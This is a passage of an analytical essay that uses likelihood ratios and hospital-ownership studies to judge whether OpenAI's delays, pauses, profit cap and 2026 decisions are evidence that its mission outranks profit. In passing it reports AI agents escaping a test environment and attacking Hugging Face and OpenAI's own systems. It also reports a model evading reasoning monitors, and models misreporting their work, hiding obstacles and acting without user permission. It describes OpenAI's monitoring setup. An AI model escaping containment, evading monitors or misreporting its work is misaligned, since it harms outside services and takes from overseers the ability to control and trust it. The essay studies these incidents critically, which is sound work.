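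People who agree on the ratio can still reach different conclusions. A sceptic who gave the mission reading a 20% probability before the unprompted pause should move to 33%, while a supporter who gave it 80% should move to 89%. They may well disagree about the ratio too, because nobody has statistics on how often profit-led AI laboratories pause. Some statisticians, called likelihoodists, accept only probabilities that follow from a precise statistical hypothesis, and would reject every figure in the table. Zlotnick reports that Bayesians answer a similar complaint by saying that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, but less openly. That reply seems right here. If a critic and a defender of OpenAI differ mainly over the 0.3, they can at least check how ordinary companies behave in comparable situations.

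Likelihood ratios from separate acts can be multiplied only if the acts are independent. Two independent, unprompted pauses would give a combined ratio of 4 and raise the probability of the mission reading from 50% to 80%. If a laboratory pauses twice over the same incident, the second pause adds little, because it was likely on either reading once the first had happened. Evidence also becomes weaker with age. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet assurance of summer 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even a trusting analyst couldn't have treated it as a permanent commitment, because governments reconsider. Similarly, a sacrifice that a laboratory made under earlier leaders or owners is weak evidence of what it wants now.

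### What hospitals did when a service stopped paying

Researchers have applied this kind of inference to American hospitals, where nonprofit, for-profit and government owners run similar institutions. Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, studied more than thirty medical services at urban general hospitals from 1988 to 2000. She sorted the services by profitability, then estimated how likely each type of owner was to offer them, adjusting for hospital size, teaching status and the local population.

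For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer open-heart surgery, which made money. 40.9% of them offered it, compared with 33.6% of nonprofits and 27.9% of government hospitals. They were the least likely to offer psychiatric emergency care, which usually lost money, at 41% compared with 48% of nonprofits and 56% of government hospitals.

Home health care is the most useful case because its profitability changed. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid generously for it until Congress cut the payments in 1997. From 1988 to 1996, the share of for-profit hospitals offering it rose from 17.5% to 60.9%, while the share of nonprofits rose only from 40.9% to 51.7%. Between 1997 and 2000, the share fell by 37.5 percentage points among for-profits, 7.7 among nonprofits and 1.5 among government hospitals.

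These figures let us calculate a likelihood ratio rather than assume one. In 1996, 51.7% of nonprofit hospitals and 60.9% of for-profits offered home health care, a ratio of 0.85, so offering it was slight evidence of a for-profit owner. If the later falls started from the 1996 levels, about 44% of nonprofits and 23% of for-profits still offered it in 2000, a ratio of about 1.9. An observer who started at even odds and learned only that a hospital offered home health care would have put the probability that it was nonprofit at 46% in 1996 and 65% in 2000.

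Horwitz concluded that the owners had different objectives, which explained the pattern better than differences in their costs of raising capital. Her data had gaps, since hospitals reported on themselves and for-profits were the least likely to answer. The larger problem in applying her method to OpenAI is that she could compare thousands of hospitals, while there are only a handful of leading AI laboratories. She also warned that differences in one or two services wouldn't be enough to infer motives. The ratio of 48 to 41 for psychiatric emergency care, for example, would move an observer from 50% to only 54%, so one sacrifice by one laboratory should rarely be decisive.

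### What counts as a costly sacrifice

An act counts as a costly sacrifice to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- It has a real cost. The laboratory ends up with less revenue, speed or advantage than it would otherwise have had. Postponing a model that didn't work yet costs nothing.
- It is a free choice. No law, contract, court order or technical failure forced the decision.
- The laboratory acts for a mission reason. A reason that someone wrote down before the decision is better evidence than one that a spokesperson supplied afterwards.
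- It brings no larger commercial benefit. The laboratory doesn't expect to earn back more than it gave up, for instance through customers' trust.
- It persists under competition. The laboratory goes on bearing the cost after rivals start to take advantage of it.

Each condition makes the act harder to explain if profit leads, and so raises the ratio. The condition about commercial benefit is the hardest to check, because it depends on the profits the company would have made had it acted differently. Antitrust lawyers have the same difficulty when they try to prove that a company gave up profit to damage a rival. In a report on monopoly that it withdrew in 2009, the US Department of Justice rejected a test that would have compared a company's short-run profit with what it could have earned by other conduct, because courts would make too many errors. It preferred, at least as a guide for businesspeople,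 to ask whether the conduct made economic sense apart from the harm to competition. For a laboratory, one can ask whether the decision would have made commercial sense to someone who didn't care about the mission. Answering that takes judgement, but it doesn't require calculating the most profitable alternative.

Starting a practice that sacrifices revenue or speed is easier than keeping it up. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading laboratories with building more safety infrastructure than any law required. It also finds that they revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. A safety practice still in place in its third year, despite competition from companies that spend less on safety, is therefore much better evidence of purpose than its announcement.

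Research on costly signals helps to distinguish promises from sacrifices already made. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways to make a statement of intent credible. A laboratory can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the start, for example on a testing facility, or commit to continuing expenses, such as regular checks on how a system behaves. It can also pay up front for something that may later recover its cost, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret. Continuing payments are the most useful evidence of purpose, because a laboratory that lost interest could stop them. A public commitment requires little of a laboratory until it is tested, and an interpretable model may turn out to be a selling point.

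Giving up revenue or speed is weaker evidence of purpose, however, when a company may be doing it to impress an audience. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that private information is hard to convey credibly when the audience knows the sender has a reason to mislead it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats "fakeability", or how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it stands for, as one of the main considerations for AI companies. A laboratory about to raise money or face a regulator has a strong reason to look willing to make sacrifices. The best evidence would be a sacrifice that its leaders expected nobody outside to notice and that later came to light through a leak or a trial.

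### Hard cases

Suppose testers find that a new voice assistant sometimes insults its users, and the laboratory postpones the launch by two months. The delay is voluntary and costs money, but launching would probably have cost more in lost customers. A profit-led laboratory would have waited too, so the delay is almost no evidence of purpose. Now suppose engineers fix the insults in two weeks, and the laboratory spends the other six checking whether the assistant could help someone plan a poisoning, a harm that people would be unlikely to trace back to the laboratory. Only those six weeks are a costly sacrifice, even though the press release describes a single delay.

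A delay that a government requested is harder to classify. If officials could withhold contracts or permits from a laboratory that refused, its choice was only partly free. Relevant evidence includes whether the laboratory lobbied against the request, whether it did more than officials asked, and above all what it does when the pressure stops. The last of these can be checked in the United States. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had established federal AI safety requirements. As with the change in Medicare payments, a laboratory that kept up the same work afterwards was no longer doing it because of those orders.

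A company that drops a product because it lost money has made no sacrifice. Executives may still say they did it to focus on the mission, and sometimes that is true, depending on what the product did and where the freed computing power went. Moving computers from an entertainment video app to safety research fits a mission-led laboratory somewhat better than a profit-led one. But if the company closed a free tutoring service for poor countries and gave the computing power to corporate customers, that would be evidence that it is led by profit, as closing a home health service was.

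A laboratory gives up almost nothing by keeping a promise whose condition never arises, such as a pledge to stop competing under circumstances that haven't occurred, so keeping it shows very little about the laboratory's purpose. Withdrawing it can show more. Suppose, in another invented example, that a mission-led laboratory has a 90% chance of keeping such a promise for five years and a profit-led one has a 70% chance. An observer who starts from even odds should put the chance that the laboratory is mission-led at only 56% if the promise is still there after five years, and at 25% if the laboratory has withdrawn it, because a profit-led laboratory is three times as likely to withdraw it. This assumes that the laboratory didn't replace the promise with a better one.

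### Objections to the test

Defenders of a commercial laboratory can argue that it doesn't need to sacrifice anything, because mission and profit coincide. Customers want safe products, and a company that sells useful AI to a billion people is already spreading the benefits. Albuquerque and Cabral (2022), in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, support this idea with a formal model in which owners who care only about shareholder value still commit their firm to a broader mission, because the commitment changes how firms act in ways that ultimately benefit shareholders.

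This objection weakens the test in two ways. Where mission and profit agree, it isn't suspicious for a laboratory to sacrifice nothing. And some acts that look like sacrifices may be part of a profitable strategy, which raises the probability in the ratio's denominator. But it is implausible that mission and profit agree in every decision. OpenAI's stated purpose covers all of humanity, including people who will never be able to pay, and the company wouldn't have needed to warn its investors in 2023 that the mission came before profit if the two could never conflict. An observer therefore needs to find the particular decisions where they did.

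Moving fast may also serve the mission. Someone may sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases sooner if nobody pauses, or that pausing would let a less careful rival build it first. A laboratory run by such people would pause about as rarely as one run for profit. Zlotnick discusses the same problem with catch-all hypotheses. "No invasion" could mean peace or heavy threats that stop just short of war, and if peace has been ruled out, troops at the border no longer help distinguish "no invasion" from an invasion. "The mission leads" also covers two cases, a cautious laboratory and a hurried one. If the cautious one would pause with a probability of 0.9 and the hurried one with a probability of 0.3, and they are equally likely, the average is the 0.6 in the table. A profit-led laboratory would pause with a probability of 0.3, so a pause is good evidence of a cautious mission over profit,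 but the lack of one can't distinguish a hurried mission from the pursuit of profit.

People at OpenAI who valued speed only for the mission would turn down revenue that slowed the research, and would have no reason to rush out a profitable feature that brought AGI no closer. They should also be able to say in advance what would make them slow down. If they can't, no observation could count against their claim to value speed only for the mission, so that claim is less credible.

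According to the argument from influence, if a laboratory pauses too often or turns away too much revenue, less scrupulous rivals will overtake it and its good intentions will stop mattering. There is some evidence of this kind of pressure among hospitals. In a later study of 2,500 urban hospitals from 2004 to 2019, summarised by Healthcare Dive, Horwitz and Austin Nichols found that the probability of offering a relatively unprofitable service was 6.2 percentage points higher at nonprofits than at similar for-profits. But as for-profit hospitals gained a larger share of a local market, the nonprofits there shifted towards profitable services. Their aims may have changed, or they may have had no money to spare, since most nonprofit hospitals have small or negative margins.

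Heavy competition makes a sacrifice of revenue or speed stronger evidence of purpose, because the laboratory gives up more by making it. It also makes the absence of a sacrifice weaker evidence against purpose, because even a devoted laboratory may have been unable to bear the loss. That excuses a laboratory from ruinous sacrifices, but hardly from small ones, and its leaders can repeat the excuse every year. If they always save their influence for a later, more important decision and never use any of it, they behave the same way as leaders who want influence for its own sake.

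A laboratory may also abandon a dangerous project without outsiders knowing, and publicising the decision might show malicious users what to try. Secrecy weakens the test more when one kind of laboratory hides more of its sacrifices than another. Suppose a mission-led laboratory pauses 60% of the time but announces only half of its pauses, while a profit-led one pauses 30% of the time and announces every pause because the publicity is useful. Outsiders would hear of a pause 30% of the time from either, so hearing of one would not help them judge whether a laboratory was led by mission or profit.

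The same arithmetic shows when the absence of a sacrifice counts as evidence. With the original figures of 0.6 and 0.3, the probability that a laboratory is mission-led should drop from 50% to 36% if it had a clear occasion to pause and is known not to have done so. If outsiders learn of only half of all pauses, for both kinds of laboratory, hearing of none lowers the probability only to 45%. If no conflict between mission and profit arose, it should stay at 50%. A critic who cites a missing sacrifice therefore has to identify the occasion, explain why a mission-led laboratory would probably have acted differently and could have afforded to, and give some reason to think the public would have heard about it.

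## What OpenAI has given up, and what it has not

OpenAI has delayed or withheld a model on safety grounds at least five times since 2019. For six years it also limited how much its investors could earn. These decisions differ a great deal in what they cost OpenAI and in how free it was to decide otherwise, so they don't count equally as costly sacrifices. Four of them came before 2026:

| | What OpenAI gave up | For how long | Stated reason | Outside pressure |
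|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publishing the full model | About nine months | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Little, and many researchers wanted the model |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Sales of its best model | About seven months | Safety testing and further training | Little, since no rival had an equal model |
| Profit cap, 2019–25 | Easier fundraising | Six years | Wealth from AGI should go to humanity | None to adopt it; investors wanted it gone |
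| Open-weight model, 2025 | An earlier launch of a free model | About three weeks past the last planned date | More tests in high-risk areas | Free models from Chinese rivals |

OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019, so withholding the larger versions of GPT-2 cost it no revenue. It released them in stages while it looked for signs of misuse. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and a laboratory that wanted attention could have made the same choice. The decision is also seven years old, and OpenAI has since changed its structure and most of its staff.

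GPT-4 is a better case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, although no law required it to wait. OpenAI said it had spent six months on alignment, and that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content. But the model was also 40% more likely to give factual answers, which any customer would want, and Microsoft was already using an early version in its Bing search engine in February 2023. A company interested only in profit would probably have done much of the same work before launch. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems fair, which would raise an undecided observer's probability that the mission took priority at the time from 50% to 60%.

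In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and modify, for the second time that summer. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that Altman wanted time for more safety tests. The reason is credible, because a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded. When OpenAI released the model that August, it also published a study in which its researchers had retrained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. But a free model earns nothing directly, so the delay cost OpenAI little revenue. The Chinese company Moonshot had also just released a strong free model, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to launch one that looked weak beside it.

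### The profit cap

OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The Economist later reported that OpenAI had agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would rise to about 620 times after ten years. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025.

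OpenAI never made enough profit for the cap to limit what anyone received. It therefore never had to act on its promise to limit investors' returns, so its withdrawal of the cap is stronger evidence of its commitment than the six years it kept it. But the cap did make raising money harder from the start, if OpenAI's lawyers were right that many investors stayed away because of the unusual equity.

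When Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would remove the cap, he said it had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI company but didn't in a world with many. This is a weak argument. If many companies compete, their profits will be modest and the cap will rarely matter. It matters mainly if one company becomes dominant, and then Altman's reason for removing it no longer applies. A better defence is that the nonprofit got 26% of the company in exchange for an uncertain claim on distant profits.

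Whether that was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let *C* be the most that everyone subject to the cap could have received, and *V* the total that OpenAI eventually pays out. Once payouts passed the cap, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth about *V* − *C*, while its new one is worth about 0.26*V*. The old claim is larger if

*V* > *C* ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35*C*

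This leaves out the nonprofit's warrant, its small direct stake under the old arrangement, later dilution and the reported yearly increases in the cap. The warrant would make up some of the difference if the share price rose enough. Roughly, though, the nonprofit is now better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if OpenAI becomes so profitable that total payouts exceed the old cap by more than a third, which is the outcome OpenAI created the cap for.

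### The summer of 2026

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026 at the government's request. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that OpenAI postponed the launch after US officials raised cybersecurity concerns, then planned a general release for 9 July. In the meantime, only a limited number of government-approved organisations could use the model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. OpenAI was only partly free to refuse, since the government regulates it and buys from it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI held the model back for longer than officials wanted.

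Later that month, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. What followed was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes. The main events were these:

- 20 July: After discovering that agents had also compromised its own research computers, OpenAI shut down the service in which its training runs executed code, then restored it with restrictions. During the following weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
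- 7 August: In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.
- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
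- 28 August: OpenAI restarted that run, though it went on holding back some smaller experimental ones.
- 3 September: OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got it first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would have it within days.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Research acceleration* (2026) describe two sets of restrictions with different causes. OpenAI paused training for two weeks because of the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had taken no part. From 7 August, it restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Press reports often combine these into a single pause and attribute it to the danger Astra posed.

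The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI is keeping to its purpose, because a company that cared only about profit would also have stopped training while its own software was breaking into its computers and other people's. Keeping the largest run on hold is better evidence, because OpenAI had already restored a more secure way of running code and could have gone ahead sooner. It said it first wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as people intend.

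The hold lasted at most 39 days, counting from the shutdown on 20 July. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, told reporters on 18 August that the company was still far from back to normal. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later. It may have met its new requirements quickly, or it may have been impatient. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI itself judged whether the run met the requirements.

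### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of its size. The larger loss was research time, and OpenAI published unusually useful figures on it.

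In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reasonably concludes that restricting one model may move computing power to other research without slowing AI development overall.

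The restrictions on Astra therefore slowed OpenAI somewhat on its best model but reduced its research activity very little. The shutdown of 20 July, which OpenAI had the least choice about, took the most research time. It caused what OpenAI calls a "sharp decline" in computing for reinforcement learning, and between then and 6 August most of the work on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

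OpenAI continually gives up computing power to monitor its models. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false, they are supposed to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers (inference means running a model rather than training it). That is much less than 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. If the monitored work made up a tenth of the total, for example, monitoring would add 2%.

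OpenAI doesn't plan to bill customers for this overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model has access to tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A profit-led company might pay for all this too, to guard against another break-in. But OpenAI will be more tempted to save money if a few years pass without an incident, and it could then cut back the monitoring without many people noticing. The expanded system was about four months old in December 2026, so OpenAI has not yet faced that temptation.

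### What OpenAI had not paid for before the break-in

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and didn't monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping close watch on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". In his view, part of the expense of the new monitoring is OpenAI catching up with ordinary good practice.

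California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state wants an injunction and civil penalties. OpenAI had already said in September that, based on retrospective tests, it believed its production safeguards, the ones it uses when customers run a model, would have prevented the incident. This helps OpenAI against the charge that it didn't know how to protect against such an attack, but it also means that OpenAI ran the test without safeguards it already had.

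There can be a good reason to switch off some safeguards. To find out how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse requests, since a malicious user might find a way around the refusals. But these tests don't require OpenAI to stop monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company had suitable monitoring tools and didn't apply them because it underestimated the system. If that is true, OpenAI failed at its mission but didn't drift from it. Internal documents showing that someone proposed the monitoring and a manager refused because of the cost or delay would be much stronger evidence of drift. The lawsuit may bring out such documents, if they exist.

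### A rule OpenAI had written for itself

OpenAI had promised to slow down in a situation like Astra's. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard.

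OpenAI followed this rule loosely. It stopped the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls and continued the rest. It can argue that it didn't need to halt everything because it had specified adequate safeguards on 7 August. That argument is hard to refute because OpenAI decides what is adequate. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached that level. Pachocki replies that some of the new protections go further than the framework requires.

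How much a written rule constrains a decision depends on who can enforce it. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That isn't much money to OpenAI, though a violation would have been embarrassing just before a stock market listing. The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes and explains the new version. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it weakened its own commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others went on. OpenAI could have given the same reason in August and didn't, which counts in its favour.

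### How much the pause counts

Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign. She was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so she had little reason to flatter him. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and that this doesn't mean a fixed delay. This is a good answer to critics who think a two-week pause is too short to matter, but it is little evidence of OpenAI's motives, because it also applies to laboratories that slow down only because they have to.

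OpenAI was under considerable pressure to slow down. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026), and the White House was preparing a process for reviewing models before release. OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and added that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If so, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pause, because it needs those researchers.

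Like OpenAI, Anthropic had disclosed incidents that summer and was preparing to list its shares, but it said in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. So the pressure didn't force every laboratory to stop. But Anthropic may have had less to fix, because its models had reached outside systems through internet access that people gave them by mistake, while OpenAI's had escaped.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superhuman AI, told Axios that keeping people in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). He is probably right, but a pause can show something about a laboratory's priorities even if it does little for the world.

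Together, the August decisions deserve a ratio of perhaps 1.5, mostly because OpenAI held the large run and still pays for monitoring. The release of Astra on 3 September counts slightly the other way. OpenAI published test results showing that Astra respected safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best previous model. But it also reported that Astra was harder to monitor and sometimes evaded the systems reading its reasoning when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first saying that its capabilities might be critical. It gave up some sales by limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, but it didn't wait until it had solved the monitoring problem.

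### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking users' permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

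OpenAI's decision to cancel a model release over safety concerns is probably the best evidence in its favour from 2026. The model was days or weeks from launch, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) points out that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would most like to have something new to show. The framework also didn't plainly require the decision, since it sets no thresholds for dishonesty towards users.

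A profit-led company might also have withdrawn the new model, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, particularly after a summer of bad publicity. OpenAI had disclosed further incidents involving its models only the week before. In a post reproduced in Drudge Retort's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen recalled asking OpenAI to reconsider releasing even the previous Astra. He welcomed the cancellation but objected that without mandatory standards, the public was "just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing".

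A ratio of 2 for the cancellation would be reasonable by itself, but multiplying it by the 1.5 for August would be wrong because the same break-in and public alarm led to both decisions.

The cancellation also delayed OpenAI less than it first seemed to. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited roughly four to six weeks longer for an improved model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, which is similar to one of the weaknesses that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the problem. OpenAI's standard evidently allows a new model to be somewhat less honest than the last one in some ways, but it's unclear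 how much less.

### Computing power for alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Keeping this promise would require a real sacrifice, because OpenAI could use the same chips to train and sell products.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving 20%.

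OpenAI answered that the commitment continued in another form. Altman wrote in August 2024 that the company would allocate at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts "across the entire company". The new commitment could be larger than the original, since OpenAI had far more computing power by then. It is also much easier to satisfy, because safety efforts could include content filters and routine testing that any company selling a chatbot would pay for, while the original promise was for research on a problem that wouldn't affect sales for years.

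The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim that it has time, but the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists. Unless OpenAI publishes how much computing power it has used for alignment research, the reported refusals remain the strongest single piece of evidence that it put its products first when the two competed for that power. The refusals concern 2023 and 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was increasing the computing power for understanding how its models reason and act, but it hasn't given a total to compare with the 20%.

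### Testing time

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, but admitted that the launch was stressful for the people involved.

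This looks like a clear conflict between mission and speed. OpenAI would have lost some publicity and hardly any revenue by waiting another two weeks, so the argument that a laboratory must keep up with its rivals is weak here. In OpenAI's defence, GPT-4o's dangerous capabilities were not much greater than those of GPT-4, which the public had already used for more than a year. A short test may have been enough, but OpenAI could not have known that when it sent out the invitations.

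The hurry seems to have been part of a trend. The Decoder mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, automated testing. In its framework, it argues that it now releases models so often that it needs tests that can keep pace, with slower expert investigations from time to time. Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, so shorter tests don't prove drift. But automation is better at checking for known dangers than at finding unexpected ones, and OpenAI has since encountered unexpected ones.

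Whether OpenAI followed its own rules in February 2026 is also disputed. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk, one below critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards it had committed to. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it reads its rules as requiring safeguards against a misbehaving model only if the model can also act on its own for long periods.

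The framework supports the Midas Project's reading somewhat better. OpenAI mentions such autonomy when it describes the risk, but the safeguards it lists for large-scale internal use are not conditional on it. The text is ambiguous, and OpenAI chose the reading that let it release the model sooner. Five months later, its agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an internal test. Those agents ran on different models, but safeguards against misbehaving models are meant to prevent this kind of danger.

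### Advertising

Altman said in 2024 that he considered advertising a last resort. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and it began the next month with adults in the United States on the free version or the cheapest subscription. OpenAI said that the ads would help pay for free access, that they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers wouldn't see people's conversations.

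Advertising fits the mission better than critics tend to admit. OpenAI wants everyone to benefit from AI, but many people can't afford a subscription. If advertisers pay for those people's use, OpenAI resembles a lender that uses profits from richer clients to serve the poor. So selling ads is by itself almost no evidence of drift, even though Altman had been reluctant to do it.

The danger is what OpenAI may do to earn more from advertisements. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned in February 2026, warned in The New York Times that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules, as had happened at Facebook. OpenAI has promised to keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics, and not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it. It would have to give up revenue every day to keep these promises, so keeping them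 could become good evidence of its purpose. An outsider would want to know whether OpenAI still keeps them after several years as a listed company, and whether it ever rejected a profitable change to ChatGPT because it made people use the product compulsively.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

In April 2025, OpenAI also added a provision to the framework that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The argument is that once anyone can get a dangerous capability elsewhere, OpenAI's restrictions no longer do much to protect the public but still inconvenience its customers.

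Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival, its own conditions require it to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are reasonable, but the last is a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards. And because OpenAI would judge the effect on overall risk itself, several laboratories with the same provision could each lower their safeguards a little in response to the others.

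A less noticed part of the framework allows something similar without public acknowledgement. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A dangerous release by another company could therefore lead the group to judge weaker safeguards sufficient, without OpenAI having to invoke the formal provision.

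OpenAI gives up nothing by having the provision, and having it is little evidence of drift, since a mission-led laboratory might want it too. OpenAI didn't cite the provision in its published case for releasing Astra, and strengthened its safeguards instead. That is mildly reassuring, although no rival had clearly created the situation the provision describes.

### Limits for everyone

Altman has preferred to slow down together with competitors. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September 2026 Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about a joint voluntary pause. At the time, OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month subscription. This gave up revenue, but OpenAI did it only because it was short of computing power.

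On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

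So far this is only a pledge, and OpenAI has given up nothing under it. OpenAI would lose no ground to its rivals under a limit that binds every laboratory equally, and such a limit might even protect a company whose newest models are hard to control. OpenAI would make a significant sacrifice if it accepted a limit low enough to stop one of its own models, and then kept to it while a competitor that hadn't agreed went ahead.

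## Whether changes were disclosed and honestly justified

How an organisation tells people about a change is evidence of why it made the change. Leaders who believe a new structure serves a purpose they share with donors and staff have little reason to hide it from them, while leaders who want something else have more reason to keep quiet until nobody can stop them. Disclosure is also useful whatever the leaders' motives, because people who hear of a plan in time can object to it, and some of their objections will be right.

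A company can publish a fact where nobody looks, or announce a change and give a false reason for it. It therefore helps to ask five separate questions:

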